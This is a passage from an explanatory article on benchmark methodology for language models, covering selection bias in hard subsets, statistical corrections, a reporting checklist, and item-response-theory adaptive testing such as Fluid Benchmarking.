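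Repeated splits can also measure the bias directly. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) chose the best of three simple rules on the same data used to score them. It then measured the bias by choosing the rule on a random half of the data and scoring it on the other half, across 2,000 splits. The average bias was 0.011 and the maximum was 0.046 across seven datasets. For a hard subset, however, the evaluator has to split the prompt configurations, not the questions, because each question's bad luck comes from the prompt used to select it and remains when the question moves to another half.

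*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrects leaderboard scores with a method called RULER. The method repeatedly draws a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranks the models on it and records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds that model's score on all the tasks. It then averages these excesses, scales the result to the size of the full benchmark and subtracts it from the leader's score. Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. In a check that ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half, the adjustment reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

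The researchers similarly adjust scores at the bottom of the ranking, which tend to be too low. The baseline is in a similar position on its own hard subset, but RULER would not correct its score. The method estimates luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, not luck in how one prompt affected each question. Resampling from a subset that the baseline has already chosen does not undo the original selection.

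A correction can make an estimate less accurate. Fontanari and Santos examined two ways of correcting the slope of change against the starting value. One, from Berry and colleagues, uses only the correlation between the measurements before and after, and it treats real differences in how individuals respond as measurement error. In Fontanari and Santos's blood-pressure model, if the true slope is −0.5, their formulas give about −0.65 without the correction and −0.03 with it, so the correction would hide almost all of a real effect.

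The other method, from Blomqvist, is unbiased in theory if the reliability r is known:

corrected slope = (measured slope + 1 − r) / r

In simulations with 100 subjects, however, its results had about twice the variance of the uncorrected slope, and with fewer than 50 subjects it became unstable. It is also sensitive to errors in the reliability, r. For example, it changes a measured slope of −0.50 to zero if r is 0.50, to −0.23 if r is 0.65 and to −0.43 if r is 0.88.

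Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and checking whether it is clearly steeper than r − 1, the slope that regression to the mean alone would produce. This still requires an estimate of the reliability, r, but readers can see both the measured slope and how the conclusion depends on that estimate.

### Reporting checklist

The fresh baseline score is the most important item to add to a report on a hard subset. A full report would do the following:

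- Name the selecting model and give its complete prompt configuration, including wording, option order and scoring method.
- Say whether the margin was signed or unsigned, what share of the questions the evaluator kept, and whether the evaluator fixed that share before seeing the intervention's results.
- Say whether the selecting model or a close relative also appears in the comparison.
- Give the baseline's score in the selecting run and its fresh score on the same questions, and calculate gains only from the fresh score.
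- Give results for the full benchmark or a random sample of it, with the number of answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
- Describe the null control, and give its score and its correlation with the baseline's margins alongside the intervention's.
- State the reliability of the margins and how many configurations went into the estimate.
- Give the number of questions, a confidence interval for the paired difference and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.
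- Say how many of the selected questions people checked for wrong answer keys, and how many were faulty.
- Print the uncorrected result next to any statistical correction, and repeat the correction with a higher and a lower reliability.
- Publish the identifiers of the selected questions and the margins for the whole benchmark, so that other people can repeat the selection.

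## Can a test adapt to the model without biasing its score?

An adaptive test chooses each new question based on the answers so far. Computerised versions of the GRE and GMAT admissions exams work this way, as Chang and Ying (2009) note in *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, and their scores are accepted as fair. A hard subset chosen by baseline margin also depends on the model's own answers, and its score is biased. An adaptive test avoids this bias because it chooses each question before the test-taker answers it and counts every answer in the score.

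### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Adaptive tests rest on item response theory, a family of statistical models that treat each answer as the result of a test-taker's ability and a question's properties. The two-parameter model gives each question a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. For a test-taker with ability θ,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises with ability.

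Suppose a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5. A model with ability 1 has an 82% chance of answering it correctly, and a model with ability −1 has an 18% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the answer would reveal much less about which model was stronger.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) measures discrimination more simply, as the correlation across models between getting one question right and the score on all the others. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or negative, so models that scored higher on the rest of the benchmark were no more likely to answer them correctly.

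A question's Fisher information measures how much its answer sharpens the ability estimate. In the two-parameter model it is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the probability of a right answer. For a given discrimination, it is highest when the language model has an even chance of answering correctly, so a question that discriminates well in general can still be nearly useless for a particular model. For a language model with ability 2, a question with discrimination 3 and difficulty −1 has an information of about 0.001, because the model is almost certain to get it right, whereas a question with discrimination 1 and difficulty 2 has an information of 0.25.

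A typical adaptive test starts with one question, estimates the model's ability from the answer, selects the remaining question that is most informative at that ability, and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions.

### Why the choice need not bias the score

Take a test of two questions, both with discrimination 1. The first has difficulty 0, and the model gets it wrong. The rule then supplies an easier question, with difficulty −1, and the model gets it right. The probability of these two results depends on the ability:

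- ability 0: 0.50 × 0.73 = 0.37
- ability −0.5: 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.39
- ability −1: 0.73 × 0.50 = 0.37

The most likely ability is −0.5. After a wrong first answer, the rule gives any model the same second question, so the choice of question multiplies all three probabilities by 1. The same results on a fixed test of these two questions would therefore give the same estimate.

Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, treat the questions a test-taker never saw as missing data and ask when an ability estimate can ignore why they are missing. It can do so in an adaptive test, because which questions are missing depends only on answers the estimate already uses. The usual formulas also assume that answers are independent once ability is known, which seems to fail when one answer determines the next question. Mislevy and Chang (1998), in *Does Adaptive Testing Violate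 Local Independence?*, resolve this paradox by including the selection rule in the notation.

Chang and Ying proved that the estimate converges on the true ability as the test gets longer. If every question has discrimination 1 and the bank has questions of every difficulty, the standard error approaches 2/√n, or 0.2 after 100 questions. If discriminations vary, the proof requires them to stay within fixed limits. In their counterexample, which no real question bank resembles, discrimination grows with the cube of the question number. A run of early wrong answers can then leave the estimate permanently more than one unit too low, because the later corrections are too small. Even when the estimate converges, a short test can still give a biased estimate, and convergence doesn't show whether the question properties were right.

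Filtering by baseline margin biases the score even if the evaluator applies the same formula to the remaining questions. Suppose 100 questions all have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and a model gets 80 right. Its estimated ability is ln(80/20) = 1.39. If the evaluator keeps the 25 questions with the lowest signed margins, these include all 20 wrong answers and 5 right ones, and the estimate becomes ln(5/20) = −1.39. The evaluator used all 100 answers to choose the questions, but the score leaves out 75 of them, all correct.

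If an awkward phrase makes a model miss a question in an adaptive test, the miss counts and the next question is easier. But the test chooses that next question before the model has responded to it, so its wording is as likely to help the model as to hurt it. A margin filter chooses questions after measuring the model's response to them, and keeps the ones where the response was bad.

An adaptive test estimates each question's difficulty from other test-takers' results, whereas a margin filter estimates it from the baseline run itself. An adaptive test also doesn't report raw accuracy, which would be nearly meaningless. When questions are matched to each model's ability, strong and weak models both get about half of them right, so only the difficulty of the questions distinguishes the models.

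### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They estimated difficulty and discrimination from the published results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, fitting a separate two-parameter model for each benchmark. They left out the six models they planned to test and any closely related models. They then tested between 61 and 94 versions of each of the six, saved at different points in training.

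One comparison was with the hard version of ARC-Challenge produced by SMART filtering, the panel method described earlier. Rank distance measures validity as the gap between a model's rank predicted from ARC-Challenge and its rank by accuracy on MMLU. Variation is the total up-and-down movement of the score during training divided by its net change, so it would be close to 1 for a score that rose steadily. The table also includes results for 100 questions, which separate the effect of choosing questions from the effect of scoring ability.

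| Questions | How chosen | Score | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | SMART filtering | Accuracy | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| 460 | Adaptively | Ability | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| 100 | At random | Accuracy | 21.9 | 10.2 |
| 100 | At random | Ability | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| 100 | Adaptively | Ability | 14.5 | 3.3 |

At 100 questions, most of the gain in validity comes from scoring ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in variation comes from choosing questions adaptively. The adaptive test's advantage in validity over the SMART subset is modest, at 1.9 places. Some of it might disappear if the subset were also scored by ability, which Hofmann and colleagues did not try. They also did not test what happens when one of the models being compared helps to choose the questions. Their results therefore show that adaptive tests are precise, but only the theory supports the claim that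 these tests avoid selection bias.

The method also avoids faulty questions, which tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, adaptive selection included an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Low-margin subsets, by contrast, collect faulty questions.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. Here "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. They calibrated the questions on some models and checked whether a short test ranked ten others in the same order as the full benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 gave a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.73 for six random ones. With 38 questions, the advantage almost disappeared (0.94 against 0.93), probably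 because the benchmark has few highly discriminating questions and a larger random sample includes some of them.

Random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on two benchmarks. On HarmBench, 17 random questions gave 0.92 and 17 adaptive ones gave 0.90. On SafetyBench, with about 3,000 of the 11,435 questions, random selection gave 0.97 and adaptive selection 0.82. Only 19 models were available to calibrate SafetyBench, which means many of the estimated discriminations may have been wrong.

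### Choosing discriminating questions once for all models

An evaluator can also use these properties to pick one fixed subset for every model. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimated discrimination from the results of 213 models on five benchmarks. It used a different statistical model, which compares how strongly models that have learned the right answer favor it with how strongly other models do. It then sorted each benchmark's questions into five groups by discrimination. Rankings on the highest group had an average correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, while the correlation for the lowest group could be negative. For models left out of the calibration, 300 MMLU-Pro questions, or 2.5% of the test, predicted the full score with an average error of 1.2 points. On ARC-Challenge, 125 questions gave an error of 2.3 points.

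Highly discriminating questions can still fail to separate strong models from each other. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, using results from 12 models on 41,871 questions. They ranked the stronger models on various subsets and compared each ranking with one based on human preferences. Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.24 with all the questions, 0.38 with the 1,000 most discriminating, and 0.90 with the 1,000 that had the highest Fisher information. The strong models' scores showed no measurable spread on the 1,000 most discriminating questions, because those questions only separated strong models from weak ones.

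The 0.90 correlation warrants some caution. The reported correlations imply that only seven models were ranked, so 0.90 means that 20 of 21 pairs were in the right order. The results used to estimate the question properties also came from these models, an overlap that Hofmann and colleagues avoided. The human preferences, however, were independent of the question selection.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

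Questions calibrated on old models may not suit new ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the calibrating models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't tell them apart for a stronger model. There may also be too few hard questions to choose from. Zhou and colleagues found that question difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the ability of a top model, DeepSeek-V3, was above 3. In the two-parameter model with discrimination 1, such a model would have at least an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1, and its answer would provide less than half as much information as its answer to a question whose difficulty matched its ability.

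The choice of calibrating models matters too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that removing the stronger ones did much more damage than removing the weaker ones, although it predicted performance from pairwise judgements instead of question difficulties. Having too few calibrating models can also be a problem. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted full benchmark scores from small subsets, in many tests using results from only 30 other models. They report that one method based on item response theory tended to underperform in this setting because it needs many models to fit well.

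A single ability score can hide changes in opposite directions. The model Amber-6.7B became less truthful on the TruthfulQA benchmark during training. Its estimated ability still rose when Hofmann and colleagues fitted one ability across all six benchmarks, because the fit gave most weight to TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. They therefore fitted each benchmark separately. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have the same problem, since a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to instructions hidden in a document.

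Adaptive tests also have a selection effect, because a rule that selects questions for high discrimination tends to pick those whose discrimination is overestimated. In *Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2012), Olea, Barrada and colleagues simulated an English test and found that this overstated the precision of the ability estimates by up to 40%, making the reported error bars too narrow. The effect was worse when fewer test-takers were used to calibrate the questions. Their smallest calibration sample was 500 simulated people, about five times the number of models used to calibrate Fluid Benchmarking. They also describe an earlier comparison of remedies, one of which was to estimate the questions' properties twice and use one set of estimates to choose questions and the other to score answers. In that comparison, matching questions on difficulty alone worked best.

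Prompt configuration is another source of error. A difficulty estimated under one format may not hold under another, and Li and Ni found that a single configuration measures difficulty poorly. Discriminating questions may be especially sensitive. In Parupudi's study, more models could come first, depending on the configuration, on the 100 most discriminating questions than on 100 random ones. An adaptive test should therefore use the configuration used to calibrate its questions, or average over several.

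### Testing one intervention

In a before-and-after study, an adaptive test removes the bias, but if the baseline and the modified model each take their own test, they answer different questions, so the evaluator can't count flips or analyse paired differences. With discrimination 1 and 100 well-matched questions per model, each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.2, and the difference between them has a standard error of 0.28. The modified model would need to gain about 0.55 units of ability for a clear result, enough to raise its chance of answering an evenly matched question correctly from 50% to 63%.

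The evaluator could keep the comparison paired by running the adaptive test on the baseline and then giving the modified model the same questions. If a single ability explains the answers well, this favours neither model, because the test selects each question before the baseline answers it. The comparison would have to include all the baseline's answers.

That condition may not hold for some interventions. Hofmann and colleagues calibrated their questions only on pretrained models and excluded fine-tuned ones. Different questions may be hard for a steered or heavily quantized model. An ability score would mean little for a model that mostly chooses option A, as the smaller Qwen model did after 4-bit rounding.

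Spagliardi and colleagues recommend these methods for expensive benchmarks that will be run on many models, because calibration needs results from many models before the first short test. For a single evaluation, they say it may be better to run the full benchmark and avoid the modelling assumptions. Testing one new prompt on ARC-Challenge requires only 1,172 single-letter answers per run, so the full test is the better choice. An adaptive test makes more sense when an evaluator is tracking dozens of versions of a model through training, or when each question takes an agent hours and someone has already published a suitable calibration.
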